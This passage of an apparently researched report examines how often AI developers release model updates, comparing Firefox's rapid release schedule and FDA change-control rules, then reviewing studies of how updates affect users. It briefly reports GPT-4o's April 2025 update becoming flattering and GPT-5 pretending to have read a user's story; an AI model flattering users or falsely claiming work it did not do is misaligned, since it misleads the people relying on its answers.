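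Mozilla's option of dropping a late feature and keeping to the schedule is much less useful for model weights. Clark and colleagues cite an analysis in which changing a random Firefox file could directly affect eight others and indirectly affect more than 1,500, but engineers can trace those connections and switch off one feature. Retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, and an AI developer usually can't remove one unwanted trait and leave the rest exactly as it was. The developer has to return to an earlier snapshot or train again, and more training may bring other changes.

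AI developers also lack a readable list of what changed inside the model. Castelluccio and colleagues could trace the lines of code that fixed a fault back to the earlier patches that had probably caused it. Comparing two sets of weights gives only billions of slightly different numbers. A developer knows which training data and reward signals it added, and can retrain without one of them to see whether the fault disappears. This is slow and expensive, but it's easier when a release contains fewer changes, so the case for small batches still applies to AI, though less strongly.

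The finding that faults didn't increase applies least well to AI models. In a typical Firefox test, someone visited two websites, then clicked Back twice and Forward twice, so the right result was obvious. Most conversations with an AI model have no single right answer, and no test suite can cover everything people might ask. Khomh and colleagues also measured crashes, which users notice immediately and software can report automatically. A model that has begun to flatter people produces no crash report, so we can learn almost nothing from Firefox's record about harm that builds up slowly.

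The loss of variety in testing probably matters more for AI than for browsers. A browser team can decide in advance which features matter most, but some of the worst AI failures are ones nobody thought to look for. A developer that releases faster by running the same automated tests more often might match Firefox's rise in test runs but lose the variety of people who would have noticed something new.

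Attackers may have less to learn about a new AI model than about other new software. They can misuse a chatbot without studying its code, and can within minutes try the tricks that worked on the last version. An update helps if it breaks those tricks, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the model stays available. Outside safety testers may get only a few days with it before launch. If both groups have to learn each new model from scratch, frequent releases could hurt the testers more.

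Rollback and staging also protect less against deliberate misuse, where the harm may be irreversible. Mozilla's release channels caught faults that became more visible as more people used the browser, but such channels would help much less against a danger that needs only one malicious user among a million. If a developer lets people download a model's weights, it can't recall them.

AI developers could still separate the release interval from the testing window, as Mozilla did. A developer that released every 49 days could give testers 12 weeks with each model, but it would have one or two models in testing at any time and would need more testers. It would also have to stop adding new abilities to a model during those weeks, as Mozilla did with features on its later channels, or the testers' results might not apply to the final model.

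The public would also fall further behind the company's internal models. If preparation took 84 days instead of 30, the average lag under a 49-day release interval would be about 109 days, almost as long as under a 170-day interval with 30 days of preparation. The developer would be more tempted to exempt urgent changes from the longer wait, so it would need to decide in advance which changes qualify and who can approve the exemptions.

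## Change control and review deadlines for drugs and medical devices

After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug or medical device, the manufacturer may keep changing it for decades. Change control is the procedure for deciding which of those changes need new evidence or permission. The FDA bases this decision mainly on how much harm a change could do, and it sets no minimum interval between changes.

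### How the FDA sorts drug changes

Before changing an approved drug, a company must judge how likely the change is to affect the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. The rules are in *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

| Potential for harm | When the company can ship | Example |
|---|---|---|
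| Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | Using a different method to sterilise the drug |
| Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives notice | Making a protein drug with equipment of a different design that doesn't affect the process |
| Moderate, in a category the FDA has exempted from the wait | As soon as the FDA receives notice | Adding a warning to the label |
| Minimal | Immediately, with a description in the next annual report | Removing an ingredient that affects only the drug's colour |

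Companies must assess the effects of every manufacturing change before they ship the drug, including changes they only have to report once a year. The lighter categories therefore save the FDA more work than they save the company. During the 30-day wait, the FDA can move a change into a stricter category. If the FDA later disapproves the change, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug.

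Under these rules, a company can strengthen a warning at once but generally needs approval before weakening one. An AI developer could likewise tighten its safety filters immediately and wait for a review before loosening them. This approach would work less well for AI, because a stricter filter might block someone who urgently needs to know whether they have taken an overdose.

A company can also get the FDA to approve a test protocol in advance for a particular type of manufacturing change. The protocol sets out the studies the company will run and the results it has to achieve. Later changes of that type may then qualify for a lighter category, because the agreed tests reduce the risk.

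### When device software needs a new submission

High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval, for which manufacturers submit clinical evidence. Many less risky devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The manufacturer then needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in its intended use.

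FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies this test to software, whether the manufacturer calls the change a patch, a hot fix or a tweak. Manufacturers make the initial decision themselves, but have to keep records that an FDA investigator can inspect. They also have to consider possible side effects, such as an operating system upgrade disrupting other parts of the device's software.

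Changes meant to make a device significantly safer or more effective will probably need a new submission too. A manufacturer can be wrong about whether a change is an improvement, as OpenAI was about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the 2016 draft of the guidance usually wouldn't require a new 510(k) for a security fix that affected nothing else, or for a change that only returned the device to its last cleared specification. A manufacturer would probably need one if a change could create a new hazard or affect how the device works clinically. By the same logic, an AI developer could restore an old snapshot without a new review, as long as the filters and tools around it still worked as before.

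The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret words in the legal test, such as "major" and "significant", differently. AI rules that require a new assessment after a "material" change have the same weakness, and developers have far less case history to help them apply the word.

### The parts of a predetermined change control plan

These rules are awkward for AI devices because each time a model is retrained on new data, its performance could change significantly. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer describes planned changes and how it will test them, and can then ship those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

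The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a change control plan should contain. The guidance isn't binding, although the law behind it is. The FDA reissued it in August 2025, and the FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a trade newsletter, says the update removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The reissued guidance includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

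A plan begins with a description of modifications. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The description should state how often updates will happen, from once a year or less to continuously. It should also state whether they will install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. A manufacturer can't use the plan to change the device's intended use.

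The modification protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four things:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep the test data separate from the training data
- what will trigger retraining, and which parts of the model may change
- which measurements the new version has to pass, and by what margin
- how the manufacturer will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the results

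The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. The comparison with the original would catch gradual drift. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record the result and leave the change out. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The assessment covers only the changes in the plan, so it is much easier to do for three planned changes than for an AI release that alters behaviour everywhere.

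Selling a device after deviating from its plan would generally break the law, and the FDA could respond by seizing devices or seeking a court injunction. Manufacturers generally need new authorisation to change the plan itself. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that they can't use the Special 510(k), a route for certain changes to a manufacturer's own device, to set up a first plan, but may be able to use it to revise one.

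### One algorithm, inside and outside its plan

In a hypothetical example from the FDA, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on new data so that it catches more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more X-ray machines.

The FDA leaves the pass marks blank, so suppose the original software catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan requires strong evidence that the new version catches at least 90%. The manufacturer tests the retrained model on 1,000 new X-rays with misplaced tubes, and it catches 920. The measured rate is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90.2% to 93.5%. The whole interval is above 90%, so the model passes.

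If the manufacturer had only 200 such X-rays and the model caught 184 of them, the measured rate would also be 92%. But the interval would run from about 87% to 95%, so the model would fail. Under the plan, the manufacturer can update the model only once it has gathered enough evidence, which may take longer than retraining it.

The manufacturer would also need a limit on false alarms, because software that flagged every X-ray would catch every misplaced tube but wouldn't help sort the queue. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will check that improving one measure doesn't make another unacceptably worse.

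If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer updates the label, records the change and ships it without asking the FDA again. But if the manufacturer uses the same X-rays to train the model to detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), it needs a new submission, even if the new function is just as accurate as the old one. The plan covered only feeding tubes, and the FDA has not considered the effects of software that also sorts patients by signs of a collapsed lung.

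A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer tests it differently. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but can't use the agreed method for establishing the right answers and substitutes another. The change needs a new submission because the FDA's agreement to the retraining depended on the test.

Frequent retraining also gives inadequate versions more chances to pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tests one a year has a 5% chance of shipping it. If it tests one a month, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes during the year is about 46%. Reusing the same test data could be worse, because developers gradually learn what scores well on the test. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this, but a plan that allows monthly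 updates may also need stricter pass marks than one that allows yearly updates.

### How much the plans are used

The FDA reports that most of the change control plans it has reviewed involve machine learning. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's account of a conference session, describes growing adoption of the plans worldwide. Neither fact shows whether devices with plans improve faster or cause fewer problems.

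Outsiders can count the devices that have plans, because the FDA recommends describing each plan in the device's public summary. Updates made under those plans are harder to count, because the manufacturer keeps the detailed record of each change in its own quality system and may never use a plan it has had authorised. To evaluate the policy, researchers would need to know how many updates each manufacturer considered, how many failed their tests, and how many it had to withdraw after shipping.

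Ropes & Gray, another law firm, doubted in its analysis of the 2024 guidance that plans would necessarily speed up changes, because manufacturers must do so much work beforehand. It also warned that the FDA's reliance on individual consultations could lead to inconsistent advice. Plans are probably most worthwhile for manufacturers that expect to make the same kind of update many times.

### What review deadlines do to decisions

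Even with good tests, reviewers can make a bad decision if they run out of time. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and in return the agency has agreed to deadlines for most reviews. The usual goal is now ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. The FDA can meet the deadline by approving the drug, refusing it or asking for more evidence.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate was very imprecise, with a 95%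 confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff disputed the data and said the agency's records didn't support the result. The authors corrected errors in their data set but maintained that drugs approved just before deadlines had more safety problems. The original odds ratios are therefore poor estimates of the size of any effect, and the case for an effect depends more on later work.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and linked those approvals to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines may have cut short discussion late in the review. Time pressure could plausibly do harm this way, because reviewers often settle the hardest questions last.

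*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near their review deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, but drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had them at less than half the rate of the others. Short reviews probably had a better record because the FDA finishes quickly when a drug's evidence is clear. A long review that ends in a hurried decision seems to be a worse sign than a short review.

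Differences between the drugs themselves might also explain the deadline effect. If reviewers spend longer on drugs with uncertain risks, those drugs will reach the deadline more often and cause more problems later, even if the deadline does no harm. Researchers can adjust for the type of drug and disease, but can't fully measure how worried the reviewers were.

Informal deadlines are another way to study the effect of hurrying. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more serious side effects, including deaths. This is better evidence about time pressure because holidays are unrelated to a drug's chemistry. It isn't a true experiment, though, because reviewers may still choose which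 files to finish before they go away.

Delay can also cause deaths. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew was about 56,000 years of life lost. These estimates depend on how much the new drugs helped, and they count harm only from withdrawn drugs. Still, they show that a deadline can make individual decisions worse while the whole system does more good, especially if the fees pay for more reviewers.

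Fixed deadlines become more dangerous when staffing falls. The FDA Group reported in September 2025 that the FDA's drug centre had lost 20% of its staff since the start of the second Trump administration. If the centre lost reviewers in the same proportion, each remaining reviewer would have to do 25% more work to meet the same deadlines.

AI developers choose their own launch dates, so they can move a deadline more easily than the FDA can. But the pressure to meet a deadline also depends on the consequences of missing it. At Mozilla, a delayed feature could go into the next version six weeks later. If the FDA refuses or delays a drug, the company can lose many months of sales. AI companies may feel similar pressure if a rival is about to launch.

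### Small changes to pacemakers and defibrillators

Deadlines affect individual decisions, but device regulation also shows what can happen over a long series of changes. In *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (2014), Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim examined pacemakers, defibrillators and similar implants from 1979 to 2012. Manufacturers change these devices by filing supplements to an existing approval. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2014) lists five types of supplement, from the panel-track supplement for major changes to the 30-day notice for manufacturing changes.

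The FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements in that period, with a median of 50 supplements per original. Many supplements were for changes in manufacturing, but 37% changed the device's design. Rome and colleagues also looked at 64 of the 180-day supplements that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2012. This type is used for significant design changes, and only 15 of the 64 included new clinical data.

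According to Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*, the FDA had approved most new cardiac implants in use as supplements to older devices. A doctor could choose a recent model without realising that the human trials supporting its approval had tested a much earlier one. Readers have a similar problem when related AI models share a system card.

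The study measured how the FDA approved changes and didn't compare patients' outcomes, so the number of supplements doesn't show that the devices were unsafe. Many changes probably helped patients, for example by making batteries last longer, and a new trial for each one would have delayed those benefits.

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, shows how a change can go wrong. It was thinner than earlier wires, and the FDA approved it in 2004 as a supplement to an existing approval, without a clinical trial. Some of the wires fractured, which could give patients painful, unnecessary shocks or stop the defibrillator from working when needed. Medtronic stopped selling the wire in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. Removing the wire is risky, so many patients had to keep it.

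These fractures often took months or years to appear, so a short trial might have missed them, and larger batches of changes wouldn't have made them appear sooner. Better monitoring and a slower expansion in the number of patients would have helped, because fewer people would have had the wire when the first fractures appeared. Downing and colleagues found a median of 4.2 years between a drug's approval and its first major safety event. Few AI models stay in use for that long, and the cause of a slow harm may carry over to a model's successor.

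### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Newer evidence covers devices that contain AI, although it doesn't isolate the effect of updates. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, or about 6%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

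The early recalls could mean that manufacturers released devices before testing them enough. But many AI devices were new when the study ended, which left less time for late recalls. Manufacturers that validate their devices in clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways, so validation may explain only part of the difference in recalls.

The FDA may class a software update that corrects a problem as a recall, even if the manufacturer doesn't take the device away. A manufacturer that monitors its product well and repairs faults quickly could therefore have more recalls than one that overlooks them. To learn whether updates cause recalls, researchers would need to link each recall to the software version that introduced the fault and compare devices that change often with similar ones that don't.

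### Where the medical analogy breaks down

The feeding-tube software has a stated use and a measurable result, and a regulator can legally keep it off the market. A general-purpose AI model usually has no single stated use or measurable result, and its legal oversight varies by jurisdiction.

Without a stated use, it's hard to decide which changes are outside a plan. Detecting pneumothorax was outside the X-ray software's plan because the software existed to check feeding tubes. But the same person may ask a chatbot to explain an X-ray, write a contract and comfort them after a divorce. Almost any change will fit a plan that lists the chatbot's use as "answering questions", while a plan that lists every acceptable use separately will be out of date before reviewers finish reading it.

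New abilities cause an even bigger problem. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that it can now predict instability in advance. The manufacturer needs a new submission if it wants to advertise this ability. Focusing on the manufacturer's claims makes sense for a hospital monitor, since doctors will mostly use it as the label directs. But a model that can attack computer networks is dangerous whether or not its developer advertises that ability. A plan for AI would need to require a new review when tests find a dangerous ability, regardless of the intended use.

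Parts of an AI model's behaviour are easier to measure than the whole. If OpenAI had needed a change control plan for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the protocol would have listed the company's usual tests. None of those tests measured flattery, so the update would have passed, and the expert testers who had doubts could not have cited a criterion it had failed.

The impact assessment might have helped more, since OpenAI would have had to consider how its new reward signal interacted with the older ones. A plan makes it harder for a developer to ignore a bad test result, but it doesn't supply the missing test. Filling that gap requires open-ended testing by people who are free to object for reasons nobody wrote down beforehand.

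Deliberate misuse also weakens the analogy. Software that reads X-rays rarely has to handle images designed to fool it, but people who want an AI model's help with a weapon will try new prompts when the old ones stop working. A pass mark based on last year's jailbreaks could therefore be nearly useless this year. Device manufacturers have to protect against hackers, but most of their performance tests assume that doctors and patients want the device to work properly.

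A legal gatekeeper matters partly because someone other than the manufacturer agrees to the tests before seeing the results. An AI company can write its own change control plan, which would be better than choosing the pass marks after testing. But outsiders have little reason to trust the plan if the company's executives can rewrite it just before a launch.

### Which parts AI developers could use

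Change control fits some parts of an AI system better than others. A filter for dangerous biology requests is quite similar to the feeding-tube software, because it has one job and makes errors that a developer can count. A plan could let the company retrain the filter at any time, provided the new version caught at least 95% of the requests that experts had labelled dangerous and blocked no more than 1% of ordinary biology questions. Red-teamers would need to add new attacks to the test regularly. Adding a second job to the filter, such as detecting requests for cyberattacks, would need a separate review.

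A router could have a similar plan if the developer had a good test of which model should answer each request. Prompt changes are harder to classify, because a few words about formatting may do very little while a few about personality can affect every conversation. New model weights fit such a plan worst. A developer could still agree on minimum scores for known problems, but it would also need open-ended testing, and the FDA's preference for a limited number of specific changes would rule out most full retraining.

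AI companies can also build products with a narrower purpose than a general chatbot. If a company sells an assistant that only summarises doctors' notes, it can define what counts as a serious omission, measure how often one happens and set a limit. It would have to check that the product is actually restricted to that purpose, since a general-purpose model underneath may still do almost anything a user asks.

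Developers of any of these products could follow the FDA's recommendation to tell users that an update may change how the product performs, and then to describe what changed, the evidence for the changes and the product's current performance. The FDA also asks manufacturers how users will see which version produced a result. A doctor who gets two different readings of the same X-ray could then tell whether the software had changed between them.

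## Experiments on people whose AI system is updated

An update to an AI system can make users' knowledge of which answers to check and how to phrase requests out of date. A doctor who sees that the X-ray software has changed, for example, still has to work out what to do differently. Experiments can show how much this worsens users' results.

### When a better assistant makes a worse team

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of AI updates using an online game about spotting defective products. An AI assistant made a recommendation about each object, and players could accept it or work out the answer themselves. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working out the answer earned nothing. The assistant's errors followed a pattern, so players could learn when to distrust it. The researchers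 then replaced the assistant with a more accurate version. When the new version made errors in cases where the old one had been reliable, the player and assistant together could do worse than before.

The payments show how this can happen. Suppose the old assistant gets 80 of every 100 objects right and the new one gets 85, fixing 10 of the 20 old errors but making 5 new ones.

| What the player accepts | Earnings per 100 objects, old assistant | Earnings per 100 objects, new assistant |
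|---|---|---|
| Everything | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Only the cases where the old assistant was right | $3.20 | $2.20 |
| Only the cases where the current assistant is right | $3.20 | $3.40 |

After the update, a player who keeps the old habits earns $1.00 less per 100 objects, while one who has fully relearned earns 20 cents more. A player who takes 100 objects to relearn would need another 500 to make up the loss. If a second update of the same kind arrived before then, the player would have been better off keeping the original assistant. An update that fixed 5 old errors and introduced no new ones would also raise accuracy to 85%, but a player who kept the old habits would lose nothing.

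Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 75 ÷ 80, or about 94%. The negative flip rate, from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), is the share of all cases that go from right to wrong, which here is 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. Some researchers, including Sheng and Lu (2026) in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the old version's correct answers, which gives 5 ÷ 80, or 6.25%. The 6.25% figure is closer to what an experienced user would notice, because that user mostly relies on the system where it used to work.

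Bansal and colleagues also examined models that predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They found that ordinary retraining didn't produce compatible updates. Their remedy adds a penalty for new errors:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right.

Setting the penalty weight λ to zero gives ordinary retraining. Raising λ preserves more of the old model's successes but usually lowers accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) found that developers can ease this trade-off by tailoring the penalty to individual users, since people who use the same system may rely on it for different cases.

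### How often language-model updates cause negative flips

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, fine-tuned successive versions of several open-weight models for the same tasks. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, yet 10.3% of questions went from right to wrong. Between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, accuracy on the same test rose from 69.8% to 78.0%, and only 3.1% of questions went from right to wrong. Such changes were generally more common where the accuracy gain was smaller, so users may notice a substantial difference even when the average score barely changes.

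A single wrong answer can also be bad luck, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Average scores rose on all three tests from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the newer model was reliably worse on 5% of the knowledge questions, 6% of the maths problems and 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks. The rates in everyday use are probably lower, because the researchers chose tests on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

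Some changes in a model's answers after an update matter only to software, because a program that expects an exact format could fail where a person reading the answer might not notice a difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored small differences in format.

The user's prompt can determine whether an update helps. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) used two fixed prompts that ask a model to grade how relevant a passage is to a search. On one set of searches, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% under the first prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under the second. AI developers also use models to grade safety tests, so replacing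 the grader may change their results even when the model under test hasn't changed.

### Preventing flips, or working around them

Echterhoff and colleagues reduce flips by training a small set of extra weights for each task. When the model being trained predicts the next piece of text wrongly, it learns to imitate the old version. Otherwise, it learns to imitate the new one. This cut flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 by about 40% and also raised accuracy, but on the same test, flips between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2 rose slightly. The method works best when the two versions are about equally accurate, which is also when flips are most common.

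Developers can also combine several models, though this takes more memory. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes an approach that uses fewer resources but still requires training an extra reference model. With any of these methods, a developer needs examples of what users rely on, which are much easier to get for a model that summarises conversations than for a general chatbot. Copying the old version can preserve its biases, so a developer that wanted to remove flattery, for example, would have to exclude flattering answers from the behaviour it tried to keep.

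Until the developer retires the old model, another option is to send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large disagreement between versions, and found none that worked across tasks and updates. They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The old model also fails on some requests that the new one handles well, which offsets the benefit.

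### Learning how to ask

Users may need to change their prompts to get the full benefit of a better model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture with an image generator in at least ten attempts. They randomly gave each person DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which. People with DALL-E 3 got about 0.19 standard deviations closer to the picture.

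To find out why results improved, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. This produced about half of the improvement. The other half came from the DALL-E 3 users' prompts, which were 24% longer on average. Those prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so people had learned something specific to the newer model.

They also learned it in a session of about 20 minutes, by looking at the pictures. This suggests that people can adapt even to a silent update if they can see at once whether the result is good. Someone asking for medical advice usually can't tell right away. Each participant used only one model, though, so nobody had to unlearn old habits, which may be the harder part of adapting to an update.

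A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. The rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, often by adding details people hadn't asked for. A change outside the image model could thus cancel much of the benefit of upgrading it, and users would have had trouble working out why.

### Recognising a harmful update

People aren't always good at judging whether an update has helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected an AI agent whose task was to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a simple grid. The agent received five updates. After each one, participants outside a control group compared the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

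Some participants saw both versions of the agent on the grid where they had just corrected it. When an update made the agent worse across a wider set of grids, these participants chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Others saw both versions on a grid where the versions' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 72.7% of the time. An update can fix the problem a user has noticed and cause new ones elsewhere, so a developer that illustrates an announcement only with fixed cases could mislead its users.

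Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of comparison. A survey asking whether people liked a developer's update notes wouldn't show whether the notes improved their decisions. The experiment is far simpler than real chatbot use, where nobody can calculate the better version's score in advance.

### Companies that have to switch models

When a developer retires a model, companies that built products on it have to find a replacement and test everything again. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affected Tursio, whose software turns plain-language questions into database searches. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k, the model Tursio had started with, but only three months' notice for its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview.

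Tursio's old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. For example, GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to put results in order when a question asked about something "over time". It follows instructions more literally than GPT-4 and infers less about unstated intent. After Tursio made its instructions more explicit, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The original model's perfect score doesn't show that it was better, since Tursio had written the prompts for it. Even rare failures can matter, because each customer question triggers an average of 33 model calls. If one call in 1,000 failed independently of the others, about 3% of questions would involve at least one failed call.

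*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier migration at Verint, which makes customer-service software. The company had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and each needs such a replacement roughly every 12 months. If the deadlines were evenly spread, the company would have about one migration a month.

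Verint tested 11 candidates to replace Claude 3 Haiku. Two couldn't produce the required format reliably and another was clearly less accurate, but most were better. The main replacement, Qwen3-32B, was about 10 percentage points more accurate on Verint's own test and 6 points more accurate on a public one, at a lower price. Verint's test had only 51 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The old prompt carried over "surprisingly well", and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it.

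Verint could reject models that made its product worse, whereas a ChatGPT user gets whatever OpenAI offers. Qwen3-32B also has downloadable weights, so Verint could run it on its own computers if a cloud provider dropped it.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought the older model back after users objected. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

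Some objections were about work. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user calls losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business", and others complain that OpenAI took away their choice. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a writer who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of their fiction and found that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. For other people, the old model had been closer to a companion. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) described it as "like a friend of my heart" and cried all morning.

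These comments show that the change hurt some people, but not how many, since people who were happy with GPT-5 had less reason to post. Many users called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no published study had measured the claims behind the protests, and concludes, as its title says, that empathy was not what changed. Researchers can't easily check what people said about GPT-4o's final version, because OpenAI hadn't released a fixed snapshot of it by August 2026. The most recent snapshot dates from November 2024.

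Users' preferences are also a poor guide to safety. OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so some of what people missed may have been bad for them. Attachment can also make a model harder to withdraw. By August 2025, GPT-4o had been available for 15 months, long enough for people to get good at using it and grow attached to it. Slower releases would disrupt users less often, but each disruption might be more painful.

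### When expertise matters less

Better models can reduce the need to know when an assistant is wrong. In the game with the defective products, players who accept everything from an assistant that is right 80% of the time earn nothing, while players who know exactly when to trust it earn $3.20 per 100 objects. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, the first group earns $3.80 and the second earns $3.96, so knowing its weaknesses is worth only 16 cents.

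Jahani and colleagues found a similar effect. DALL-E 3 helped weaker performers most, which narrowed the gap with stronger ones. Together with Verint's success in reusing an old prompt, this is good evidence that users don't have to start again with every release. But rare errors are also harder to learn from. A user who sees one mistake in every 100 answers may never find the pattern, which is still worth knowing if each mistake costs $1,000 instead of 16 cents.

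### What happens when people skip a version

None of these experiments varied how often updates arrived. Bansal and colleagues changed the assistant partway through the game, Solomon and colleagues gave everyone five updates, and Jahani and colleagues never switched anyone's model. Xu and Wu provide the closest evidence, having compared GPT-5.4 both with the next version and directly with the one after it, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of questions on which the newer version did reliably worse.

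| Test | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Sum of the two updates | GPT-5.4 straight to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 5.0% | 4.4% | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| Maths | 6.0% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Following instructions | 8.3% | 13.3% | 21.6% | 13.3% |

A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen far fewer reliable losses, partly because performance on some questions fell and then recovered, or rose and then fell again. They would also have missed GPT-5.5's improvements, including a 7.3-point rise in the average maths score. Whether skipping was worthwhile would depend on what they used the model for and how serious each new failure was for them.

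These results complicate the earlier learning-curve arithmetic, in which users lose about as much expertise to several small updates as to one large one. The losses are similar only if the small updates add up to the same total change. If each update partly undoes the last, people who take every one have more to relearn, even though they end up with the same model. An experiment could test this directly by moving all participants from the same old version to the same new one, some in one step and others through five intermediate versions, and counting their mistakes along the way.

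## Measuring unannounced changes and tracing incidents to a version

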